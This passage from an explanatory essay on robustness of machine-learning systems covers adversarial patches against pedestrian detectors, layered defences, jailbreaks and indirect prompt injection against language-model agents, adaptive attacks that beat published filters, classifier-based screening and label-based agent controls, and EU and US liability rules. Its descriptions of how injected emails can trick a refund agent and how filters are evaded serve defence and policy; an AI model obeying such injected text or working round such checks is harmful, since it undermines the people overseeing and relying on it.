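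*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) follows the same method and scores each model by its accuracy on shifted images divided by its accuracy on ordinary ones. That ratio can favor a less accurate network when adversarial training has lowered its accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose one network scores 95% in summer and 76% in winter, and an adversarially trained one scores 84% and 71%. The second has the better ratio (0.85 against 0.80) but is less accurate in both seasons, so the company should compare the winter accuracies directly.

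When the developer controls the objects a network must recognise, Salman and colleagues suggest changing the objects instead of the network. They designed stickers that make an object easier for a network to recognise. A sticker covering 5% of the image raised accuracy on corrupted photographs by an average of 31.7 points, although neither the sticker nor the network had been trained on those corruptions. The robot company can't put stickers on pedestrians, but it could put them on its charging stations to help robots find the stations in fog. It should then expect somebody to put a copy on a wall, which could mislead the robots.

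### A patch in poor light

A system can also face bad weather and an attack at the same time. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) combined ready-made adversarial patches with ordinary image noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. The last column of the table gives the range over three kinds of noise.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Patch | Patch and noise |
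|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 1.6–3.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 12.5–19.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 62.8–68.2% |

Detectors suffered too, although the patches weren't designed for them. The score for Faster R-CNN fell from 36.9 to 33.6 with a patch and to 20.9 with a patch and noise. (These scores average over many kinds of object and aren't comparable with the AP figures for people.)

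Kumar and Agarwal don't report accuracy with noise alone, so some of the second fall may not be due to the patch. There is some evidence that noise makes the patch more effective. For ResNet-50, the attack's success rate rose from 7% to about 30% when noise was added. That rate seems to count only the wrong answer the patch was designed to cause, since the network was already wrong far more than 7% of the time. Either way, a company that tests patches and darkness separately would miss the combination.

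Kumar and Agarwal also trained simple classifiers to detect whether an image contained a patch. On one collection of everyday photographs, the best classifier for familiar patch designs was right 99% of the time. When they trained on one design and tested on nine others, a different classifier did best, at 80%, and noise lowered accuracy by another five or six points. The company should therefore choose a patch detector by its score on unfamiliar designs, even if another scores higher on familiar ones.

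### Train for more, or add another layer?

Designers can either widen the set 𝒮 and accept some loss of accuracy, or keep 𝒮 narrow and add a layer that fails in different circumstances.

The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of when widening 𝒮 is worthwhile. In the CIFAR-10 results by Maini and colleagues, moving from ℓ∞ training to the combined method lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 2.2 points and raises it under the worst of the three attacks by 31.4 points. If an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the change breaks even when attackers alter about one image in 1,400. Starting from the ℓ2 network, the loss is 9.1 points and the gain 19.5, so the break-even rate is about one in 215. A company that already uses ℓ∞ training therefore gives up fairly little accuracy on unaltered images by widening 𝒮, while one with an accurate ℓ2 network gives up much more.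 Both break-even rates assume that the attacker picks the worst of those three attacks, which excludes warping, clothes and any other kind of attack.

An extra layer can cover threats that nobody listed. How much it helps depends on how often both layers fail together:

$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{first fails})\times P(\text{second fails}\mid\text{first fails})$$

If the camera misses 2% of pedestrians, the distance sensor misses 1%, and their failures are independent, then 0.02% of pedestrians are missed by both. A sensor that always fails when the camera does would not detect any of the pedestrians the camera misses.

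The rule for combining layers also matters. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* warns that two classifiers, each robust to one kind of attack, may be robust to neither when combined, because the system has no basis for choosing between them when they disagree. The robot avoids this problem if it stops whenever either layer detects a person. An attacker who wants to cause a collision must then defeat both layers, but the robot also stops for false alarms from either one.

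### Nine defences with one weakness

Some of the nine defences in the clothing experiment alter the image, some limit the detector's features, one retrains the detector, and one adds a frame. A robot could run all nine and stop if any of them found the wearer. If the defences failed independently, the percentages in the table imply that all nine would miss the wearer in about 0.2% of frames with the first set of clothes and about 23% with the second. The designers of the second set had taken only two of the nine defences into account.

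The true figure for the second set could be as high as 65%, because the defences don't fail independently. SAC and NAPGuard scored exactly the same as the undefended detector on every set of clothes, so they probably did nothing. LGS and IDBD caught most of the first set but failed against the second, even though nobody had designed it to defeat them.

All nine defences depended on the same camera and the same detector, and most were designed for a small suspicious area. When the pattern covers most of a person, a filter that removes it probably removes the person too, so a tenth filter of the same kind would be unlikely to help much.

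An outfit like this shouldn't affect the distance sensor, but layers can also share a weakness without any attacker. Suppose the camera misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and the sensor misses 0.5%. In heavy rain, which falls 5% of the time, they miss 20% and 10%. Overall, the camera misses 1.95% and the sensor 0.975%, and multiplying those rates gives 0.02%. But the actual rate at which both miss is 0.95 × 0.005% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.10%, more than five times as high. Nearly all of those failures happen in the rain.

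The company should therefore test the layers together in conditions that are hard for both, and count how often they fail at the same time. The tests should include people in patterned clothes at dusk and in rain. If 300 independent trials in heavy rain produce no joint failure, the 95% upper bound on the joint failure rate in such rain is about 1%. That bound is useful, but it is far too high to establish the 0.02% that the company would have got by multiplying the layers' separate failure rates.

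## Do the same choices arise for language models and agents?

A *large language model* responds to text by generating more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An *agent* is a program that sends text to such a model, carries out the action the model picks, adds the result to the text, and repeats. Suppose the robot company rents a language model to chat with customers and to run an agent that helps staff with email. The agent can redirect parcels and issue refunds.

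The company again has to assume which threats it will meet. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues keep the attacker's goals of availability, integrity and privacy and add a fourth, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. Three threats matter most here:

- **A user who wants forbidden output.** An input that gets past the restrictions is a *jailbreak*. The attacker is the person typing.
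- **Instructions hidden in material the model reads.** This is *indirect prompt injection*. The attacker is a third party, such as someone who emails the company, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues trace the problem to the way these models take in text: instructions and data arrive through the same channel.
- **Unfamiliar users or tasks.** If the company starts to deliver medicines, customers will ask about doses. A model's safety training covers less ground than the rest of its training, so it may understand a request that its safety training didn't prepare it for. Attackers exploit this gap, but honest customers can fall into it too.

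Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, cover all three by defining an attack as any input that may lead to output the developers didn't intend, whatever the motive. That definition works for counting incidents but is less helpful for choosing a defence, because an attacker, unlike an honest customer, may rewrite a question to get around the latest fix.

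| Threat | What developers build | Nearest equivalent for the robot's camera |
|---|---|---|
| A user who wants forbidden output | Training on simulated attacks, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring of accounts | Adversarial training and patch detection |
| Hidden instructions | Limits on what the agent may do after reading untrusted text, plus training and screening | A certified defence, or the rule to stop when something is close |
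| Unfamiliar users or tasks | Regular review of real conversations, then retraining | Drift monitoring |
| Failures nobody has listed | Training against disturbances of the model's internal states | Generic detection, though that acts in use rather than in training |

### A boundary made of words

An adversarial patch has a size and a place, so a developer can write down the set 𝒮 of permitted changes and train against the worst of them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why this doesn't carry over. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so it makes sense to ask what happens close to a given photograph. Instructions for building a weapon are forbidden whatever the user typed, so there is no original input for an attack to stay close to. The set of permitted inputs becomes every text the model can accept, and the limit moves to the output:

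$$J\big(x,f(x)\big)=0\quad\text{for every text }x$$

Here f(x) is the model's response to x, and J is a judge that returns 1 if the response breaks a written policy and 0 if it doesn't.

Nobody can check a language model on every text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ messages of 100 tokens. Gradient-based searches for attacks work poorly because a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than programs do.

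The judge, usually another language model, can also introduce errors. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can fool judges too. A defence may also contain a filter that resembles the judge and misses the same harmful answers. If 1,000 attacks produce 100 harmful answers, and the filter blocks only the 80 that the judge can recognise, the test reports no successful attacks although 20 harmful answers got through.

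Even the performance a language model loses when a defence is added is hard to measure. For a pedestrian detector, developers can measure the drop in accuracy on clean inputs. But people use a language model for an open-ended range of tasks, so no fixed test set can cover everything the defence might have made worse.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies to this pessimism. One is that bounded perturbations were always an artificial problem, as Gilmer and colleagues argued, so perhaps researchers have moved on to the real one. Another is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier in one respect, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs rather than get every answer right. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms. They accept that newer models are probably harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case.

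### Training the model itself

Developers can train a model on simulated attacks so that it refuses forbidden requests or ignores instructions in an email it reads. Such defences do well in tests until someone designs an attack specifically for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One model trained to resist injected instructions let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones.

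The group includes Carlini and Tramèr, who helped break the image detectors years earlier, and they think the field has forgotten what it learned then. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The attackers had a lot of computing power and the tests differed between defences, so the figures don't rank the 12 defences. But they show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is almost worthless as evidence that a defence will withstand a determined attacker.

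Recomputing the attacks throughout training, as developers do for images, is very slow with text. One well-known automated attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a single 20-token string.

Developers can get around this problem by disturbing the model's internal states instead of its input. These states are long lists of numbers that the model calculates as it processes text, and they can change smoothly, so gradients work again. The developer looks for a small change to the numbers that makes a bad response more likely, then trains the model to respond properly despite it. The developer doesn't need to know which text would produce that change, which is why Casper and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 for failures that developers haven't foreseen.

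This restores a limit on size, but the limit applies to changes in the model's internal states rather than to the text an attacker can write. Some disturbances within the limit may match no possible text, and a real attack may push the internal states well outside it. Rando and colleagues count this method among those whose security nobody can formally quantify. Circuit Breakers is a different training method that also works on internal representations, and Nasr and colleagues got past it with adaptive attacks in 100% of their tests.

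### Screening against a written policy

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a classifier around it. Unlike the generic detectors for camera frames, this classifier scores text for a harm named in the policy, even if the text looks ordinary. The developer lists harms instead of attacks, and there are far fewer harms to list.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including four such filters. Adaptive attacks beat three of the filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against careless attackers.

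The best evidence of a filter holding up comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers trained from a "constitution", a written policy on what the model may and may not discuss. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

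1. While the model writes its answer, a *linear probe* scores each token. It takes the internal numbers ψ that the model has already calculated for that token and computes z = W·ψ + b, where training sets W and b. A positive z means "probably harmful".
2. A running average smooths the scores, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm.
3. If the average passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, a small language model trained for the purpose reads the request and the answer together and gives its own score.
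4. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, which points to a harmless exchange. If the second classifier gives 3, the result is 2.45.

Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an unfinished answer. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards rating the shared opening "50% harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the smoothed score. A token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The harmless opening therefore adds little to the loss, while a confident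 false alarm adds a lot, which is appropriate when one alarm cuts off the answer.

The probe adds very little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already produced. For one model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small model. The probe also makes rather different mistakes from the second classifier, so each can catch some of what the other misses.

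Anthropic tested each version by paying people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a method that worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (previous system = 100) |
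|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. At most one ordinary exchange in 2,000 gets a mistaken refusal, since the refusals counted include correct ones. The new system adds roughly 0.8% to the cost of running the model, assuming the previous system added 23.7%, as the first version did.

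The savings are clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed. Experts outside the reward programme found methods that worked on most questions against a version of the two-stage system that lacked the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

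The figures of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and a 90% attack success rate measure different things. Nasr and colleagues report how often an attacker reaches the goal after searching. Cunningham and colleagues divide the vulnerabilities found by all attempts, including the failures before a success, and a method that works once may keep working until somebody fixes it. Their test does show that a well-funded developer can make a narrow set of harms slow and tedious to reach. The table's figures for this system come from the programme run by Anthropic, its developer, though government institutes in the UK and the US also tested versions of it.

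### Limiting what an agent may do

None of that screening would stop an email from tricking the company's agent into issuing a refund. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a stricter principle for agents, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The developer assumes that the model will sometimes be tricked and limits the harm that can result.

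Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, build an agent called FIDES on similar lines. In the robot company's case, it would work like this:

1. **Label everything.** A request from a member of staff is trusted, and an email from outside is untrusted. Each item also carries a list of people who may read it.
2. **Pass the labels on.** Anything the model derives from untrusted text is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.
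3. **Hide untrusted text.** The model that plans the work sees only a name, such as "email 1", which it can pass to a tool. A second model, which has no tools, can read the email and return an answer in a fixed form, such as "complaint" or "not a complaint".
4. **Check every action.** Before a refund goes out, an ordinary program checks the labels. If the planning model has opened an untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the program blocks the refund or asks a person.

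The program in step 4 does not check whether an email is malicious, so the wording of the attack makes no difference. FIDES is similar in this way to the masks used to prove robustness against patches. An injected instruction still has no equivalent of a patch's size, but it does have a location, because it must arrive through a source that the company has labelled untrusted.

The guarantee holds only if those labels and the policies are correct and the company can trust the user, planning model and tools (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). If the company labels its customer database as trusted and forgets that customers can write their own delivery notes, anyone can put an instruction there. The checks also cover only actions, so a lie in an email can still make a summary wrong. They don't stop a member of staff from deliberately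 misusing the agent, because the design assumes that the user is honest.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. FIDES stopped every injection attack in the benchmark when it had suitable policies. Every agent they tested, including FIDES, let attacks through when the policy checks were switched off.

Defences of this type make agents process more text and can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, according to Kolluri and colleagues. But they consider the usual comparison unfair, because it gives the defended agent no human help and assumes that a person would approve everything the undefended agent does. Many real products already ask for approval before any risky action, so Kolluri and colleagues also count approvals. They find that basic label checks can cut approvals by up to a factor of 1.5 without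 reducing the number of tasks completed.

The paper's own agent, Prudentia, goes further by telling the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It can also ask a person to vouch for a whole document, so a harmless email containing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten.

That saves time, but it puts more of the risk on one decision, because a person who vouches for an email without reading it properly allows everything that follows. Asking ten times isn't obviously safer, since Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirming things. The approval counts don't show which is safer, because they come from runs without an attacker and assume the person would say yes.

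This looks like the best available defence for the refund agent. The company can describe the dangerous actions exactly, even though it can't describe the dangerous emails, and delaying a refund until a person reviews it does little harm. The defence would help much less with an agent that has to read an unfamiliar document and act freely on its contents.

### Watching how people use it

Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks will succeed. They arrange defences in five layers, from the user interface to human or automated checks on the answer, and add a sixth that records incidents and updates the other five. Vassilev and colleagues likewise recommend that developers log use, act against malicious users, and keep testing after release, because new attacks make old test results out of date.

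Monitoring can link thousands of failed attempts on a chat service to one account, which the company can then close. The robot lacks this advantage because a stranger who tests patches on a street corner is anonymous. Anthropic's testers needed many attempts for each success, so a real attacker working the same way would give the company plenty of warning. An attacker with several accounts would be harder to spot, and one with a copy of the model could practise in private.

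For honest users, the company can have people review a random sample of conversations every week, as it does with camera frames. If customers have begun to ask about doses, the sample will soon include some of those questions, and the company can send them to a pharmacist while it decides whether the model should answer them. Neither a classifier that screens for weapons nor a check on refunds would have flagged these questions.

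## Who answers for the choice, and what must be recorded?

When the robot company left snow out of its operating domain and bounded perturbations out of its training, it also decided which failures nobody would prepare for. Most of the harm from those failures would fall on pedestrians, who had no say in the decision and mostly don't know that anyone made it. It seems fair that whoever picks a threat model should have to justify it to the people it leaves exposed.

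A company that counts only its own costs also tends to choose too little protection. By the earlier break-even estimate, if an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, patch training is worthwhile once patches appear in about one frame in 5,000. Suppose the company pays for only a tenth of the harm from an attack and the injured person bears the rest. The ratio for the company is then 10, and the training isn't worthwhile for it until patches appear in about one frame in 500. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the company saves money by skipping a defence that would benefit people overall.

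### Unforeseen threats and careless customers

A developer who fails to stop a new kind of attack has a good defence the first time it happens, because nobody can foresee every threat. That defence is much weaker once somebody has published a working pattern or a robot has hit a person wearing one, because the developer could then have found out about the threat. Accepting ignorance as a complete excuse would favour the companies that looked least. Developers therefore have a duty to monitor for new threats. They can also choose what the robot does when its predictions are uncertain, since it can stop without anyone having identified the threat.

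Another reply is that the customer controls the conditions of use. Suppose the company also rents robots to a supermarket, and the manager sends one out in the snow. The company could hardly have prevented this if it wasn't told, but it could have stated the robot's limits in terms a shop manager can apply. For example, it could have written "keep the robot indoors if the forecast includes snow" instead of "avoid adverse visibility", which leaves the manager to guess what counts as adverse.

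Stating a limit isn't always enough, though. A manager can't make use of the fact that the detector resists patches up to a certain size, and pedestrians don't read the manual. If the company can cheaply program the robots to refuse deliveries when snow is likely, it should do that as well as print a warning. A manager who then disables the block takes on most of the responsibility.

Limits also go out of date. If the company learns of a new attack and can send every robot a better network overnight, leaving the old network in place is a new decision, and the company answers for it too.

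### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns much of this argument into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. It puts most of them on the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and some on the *deployer*, who uses it. In *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) list 23 duties related to robustness. Articles 9, 13, 15 and 73 in the table below are on their list. Article 72, on monitoring after sale, isn't, but it matters just as much for a threat model:

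| Article | The provider's duty | What it would mean for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks | List and rank the threats, including likely misuse |
| 13 | Give instructions that state how robust the system is and where its limits lie | Tell the supermarket about snow |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Choose and test the defences |
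| 72 | Monitor performance after sale | Label a sample of frames every week |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Report a collision that seriously injures someone |

Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who try to change how the system behaves by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

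A busy shirt that confuses the detector by accident would therefore come under paragraph 4, and one designed to confuse it would come under paragraph 5. Drift fits best under paragraph 1, which requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. The wording for attacks is also softer, since security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A provider can therefore leave out a defence if it can show that the risk doesn't justify it.

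### When the duties start, and whether they cover the robot

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

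The robot probably counts as machinery, and under the amendment Article 15 won't apply to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that is a safety component of a machine, if the machine also needs an outside assessment. Unlike a route planner that only saves time, a pedestrian detector is a safety component because its failure endangers people. The company should check whether its robot needs the outside assessment, but it would be sensible to treat Article 15 as a preview of its obligations either way.

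For systems that the AI Act covers directly, Parliament and Council also exempted models already on sale before the relevant date, including new copies of them, until the provider significantly changes the design. This gives providers time but could discourage some from redesigning their systems to improve robustness. The amendment doesn't settle whether retraining a network against a new attack counts as a significant change.

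### How robust is "appropriate"?

The Act contains no test, metric or pass mark for robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves providers with little idea of what they must demonstrate. Nolte and colleagues (2024) also find shortcomings in the provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, and want to bring the legal terms closer to those of machine-learning research. The vocabulary is an obstacle because researchers use "robustness" to cover both attacks and drift, while the Act puts attacks under "cybersecurity".

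Technical standards are supposed to fill the gap. If a provider follows an official *harmonised standard*, its system is legally presumed to comply. But when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the EU had adopted only one robustness standard, a general overview of ways to assess neural networks. European standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline and expected to finish in early 2026. In July 2026, Parliament and Council still cited late standards as a reason for postponing the duties. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

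*Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists points that need judgement in context, including whether robustness tests cover "all relevant scenarios". Misjudging them could be expensive, because the maximum fine, according to the guide, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

There is still a good case against requiring every system to reach the same score. Tamponi and colleagues compare two networks that classify medical images. One detects kidney cancer on tissue slides, and researchers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other finds signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and they trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Requiring both networks to reach a set score against the PGD attack would be of little use for the X-rays, and requiring a score on foreign patients instead would reveal little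 about how well the slide network resists attacks.

The comparison also illustrates the danger of leaving the choice to the developer. A hospital could face new scanners and attackers with either network, and the comparison gives no evidence that attackers are more likely to target kidney slides. The developers may have chosen the tests based on their own interests as much as on the risks. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that refer to more detailed ones for each field, with a list of relevant disturbances and a shared, regularly updated collection of test methods. That seems better than either a single number for every field or the word "appropriate" alone, since a provider that skipped a listed disturbance would at least have to explain why.

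### Arguing that the defences are good enough

Until such standards exist, a provider can make its case in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues build one from the duty in Article 15(5), and their format includes counterclaims as well as supporting evidence. One for the robot might go like this:

- **Claim.** The robot stops for a person who wears a printed adversarial pattern.
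- **Context.** The person is one or two metres ahead, and the robot is moving at walking pace within its operating domain.
- **Strategy.** Two layers, a camera and a distance sensor, would both have to miss the person.
- **Evidence.** Results from trials with printed patterns that the company kept out of training.
- **Counterclaim.** Heavy rain weakens both layers at once.
- **Answer to the counterclaim.** Results from trials of both layers together in heavy rain.

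The counterclaim is probably the most useful part, because the company has to write down how the argument could fail. Somebody who didn't design the defence should write the counterclaim. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues acknowledge that people have to build the arguments by hand, which makes it harder to keep them up to date with new attacks.

A checklist is easier to maintain. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate the Act into checks under 11 headings. For robustness, an assessor would confirm that the system has drift detection, backup components and a way to hand control to a person, and that someone has carried out adversarial testing. A company could pass that last check after a single weak attack, which would reveal little about the system's resistance to adaptive attacks. An assessor should also ask who the attacker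 was, how much access they had and how long they spent.

### If the robot injures someone in Europe

The AI Act deals mainly with regulators. An injured pedestrian who wants compensation would turn to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product.

The pedestrian has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable uses, the effects of any learning after sale, and relevant safety rules, including those on cybersecurity. If the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect. So the AI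 Act's duties, or their equivalents for machinery, may matter in court as well as to regulators.

If the robot was defective, the company's liability to the pedestrian isn't reduced when somebody else's attack contributed to the accident. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation to an injured person who is at fault, such as a fraudster who stages a collision.

The directive allows a defence for risks that nobody could have discovered, unless a member state has restricted it. The test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so what the company's own engineers knew doesn't matter. A company would struggle to claim in 2026 that printed adversarial patches were undiscoverable, because researchers have published so many. The defence would be more likely to apply to an attack that used a principle nobody had described.

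Software updates extend the company's liability beyond the date of sale. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It can't use that defence if the defect comes from an update it controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The robot company controls the network in every robot, so it has to keep following the research for as long as it does.

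A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its threat model. A lawyer may therefore warn the engineers not to write down the threats they chose to ignore. That advice is risky, because the court will presume the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence. A written reason for excluding a threat may look bad after an accident, but probably not as bad as having no reason at all.

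### Foreseeability in American negligence law

American negligence law focuses on the company's conduct, though the details vary somewhat between states. The injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Foreseeability matters much more here, but courts usually ask about the general kind of harm. The company would need to have foreseen that someone might hide a pedestrian from the camera, but perhaps not the pattern on the shirt.

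A well-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a distance sensor costs $200 over a robot's working life and prevents a one-in-500 chance of a collision that would cause $150,000 of harm. P × L is $300, so leaving out the sensor would be negligent. If the chance were one in 1,000, P × L would be $150 and the company could defend leaving it out. This is close to the break-even calculation for robust models, except that L includes the pedestrian's loss, which a company might leave out of its own accounts.

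Someone else's crime can relieve a careless company of liability, but usually not when the company was careless because it failed to guard against the risk of that crime. A company that knew about printed patches and ignored them could therefore remain liable for a collision that a stranger caused with one.

The company also cannot rely on the fact that few others defend against patches. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radio receivers, but Hand held the owner responsible because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning would probably apply to a cheap distance sensor, but much less clearly to patch training, which helps some detectors far more than others.

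US product liability law is a separate route to compensation. In design-defect cases, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so the choice of which threats to defend against matters there as well.

### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

Medical device regulation is one example of how to deal with a model that has to change. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for machine learning because retraining is a standard response to drift. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

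Take a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan would have three parts, which I've filled in here with invented details:

1. **The planned changes.** The manufacturer will retrain the model on scans from two more brands of scanner.
2. **The protocol.** It will collect and label scans in a stated way, retrain the model, and test it on 1,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The share of bleeds the model finds must not fall by more than one percentage point on any scanner it already supports. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will release the update and tell hospitals.
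3. **The impact assessment.** It explains the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks.

If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another review. If it fails, the old version stays in use. A version that also diagnoses tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new submission. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't trigger another assessment if the provider specified them before the first one.

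This arrangement suits expected drift well, because the manufacturer has to state which changes it expects and what would count as success. It suits attacks less well, because an attacker can design something new to get past a fixed test that the regulator approved two years ago. A plan for the robot could instead specify a procedure, such as giving an outside tester full access to each new network for two weeks.

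Approval in advance also doesn't show how a device performs in hospitals. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe how they will monitor performance. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect and respond to drift, but this request created no new duty.

In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) want manufacturers to document the threat model and robustness tests, and hospitals to run quality checks with their own experts. They base this on radiation therapy, where clinics use extremely complex machines safely by analysing how each step of a treatment could fail. In a common version of this analysis, staff score each failure from 1 to 10 for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiply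 the scores. For the robot, winter dusk might get 9 × 6 × 3 = 162, and a printed patch 2 × 7 × 9 = 126. The patch scores nearly as high although it is much rarer, because the company would find it hard to notice. Multiplying the scores is crude, but it helps keep failures that are rare and hard to detect on the list.

### Supplier, developer and deployer

Several organisations may share the work. Suppose the robot company starts from a network that a supplier trained, and the supermarket operates the finished robot:

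| | Model supplier | System developer (the robot company) | Deployer (the supermarket) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows best | Training data and known weaknesses of the network | How the network, sensors and brakes work together | Local streets, staff and customers |
| Should do | Disclose test results and failure modes | Choose the threat model, test the whole robot, state limits, send updates | Follow the limits, watch the robots, report odd events |
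| Answers mainly for | Hidden or misdescribed weaknesses | Threats left out without good reason | Use outside the stated limits |

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Most free, open-source components are exempt. The Product Liability Directive also excludes free software developed outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its product is still liable for defects. A company that downloads a free detector may therefore have to answer for it alone.

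If the supermarket turned an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, it would become the provider. Under the amended Act, the original provider would then have to tell the supermarket about "known limitations and failure modes". Parliament and Council exempted any original provider that has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. This exemption looks generous, because one sentence in the product's terms could remove the duty.

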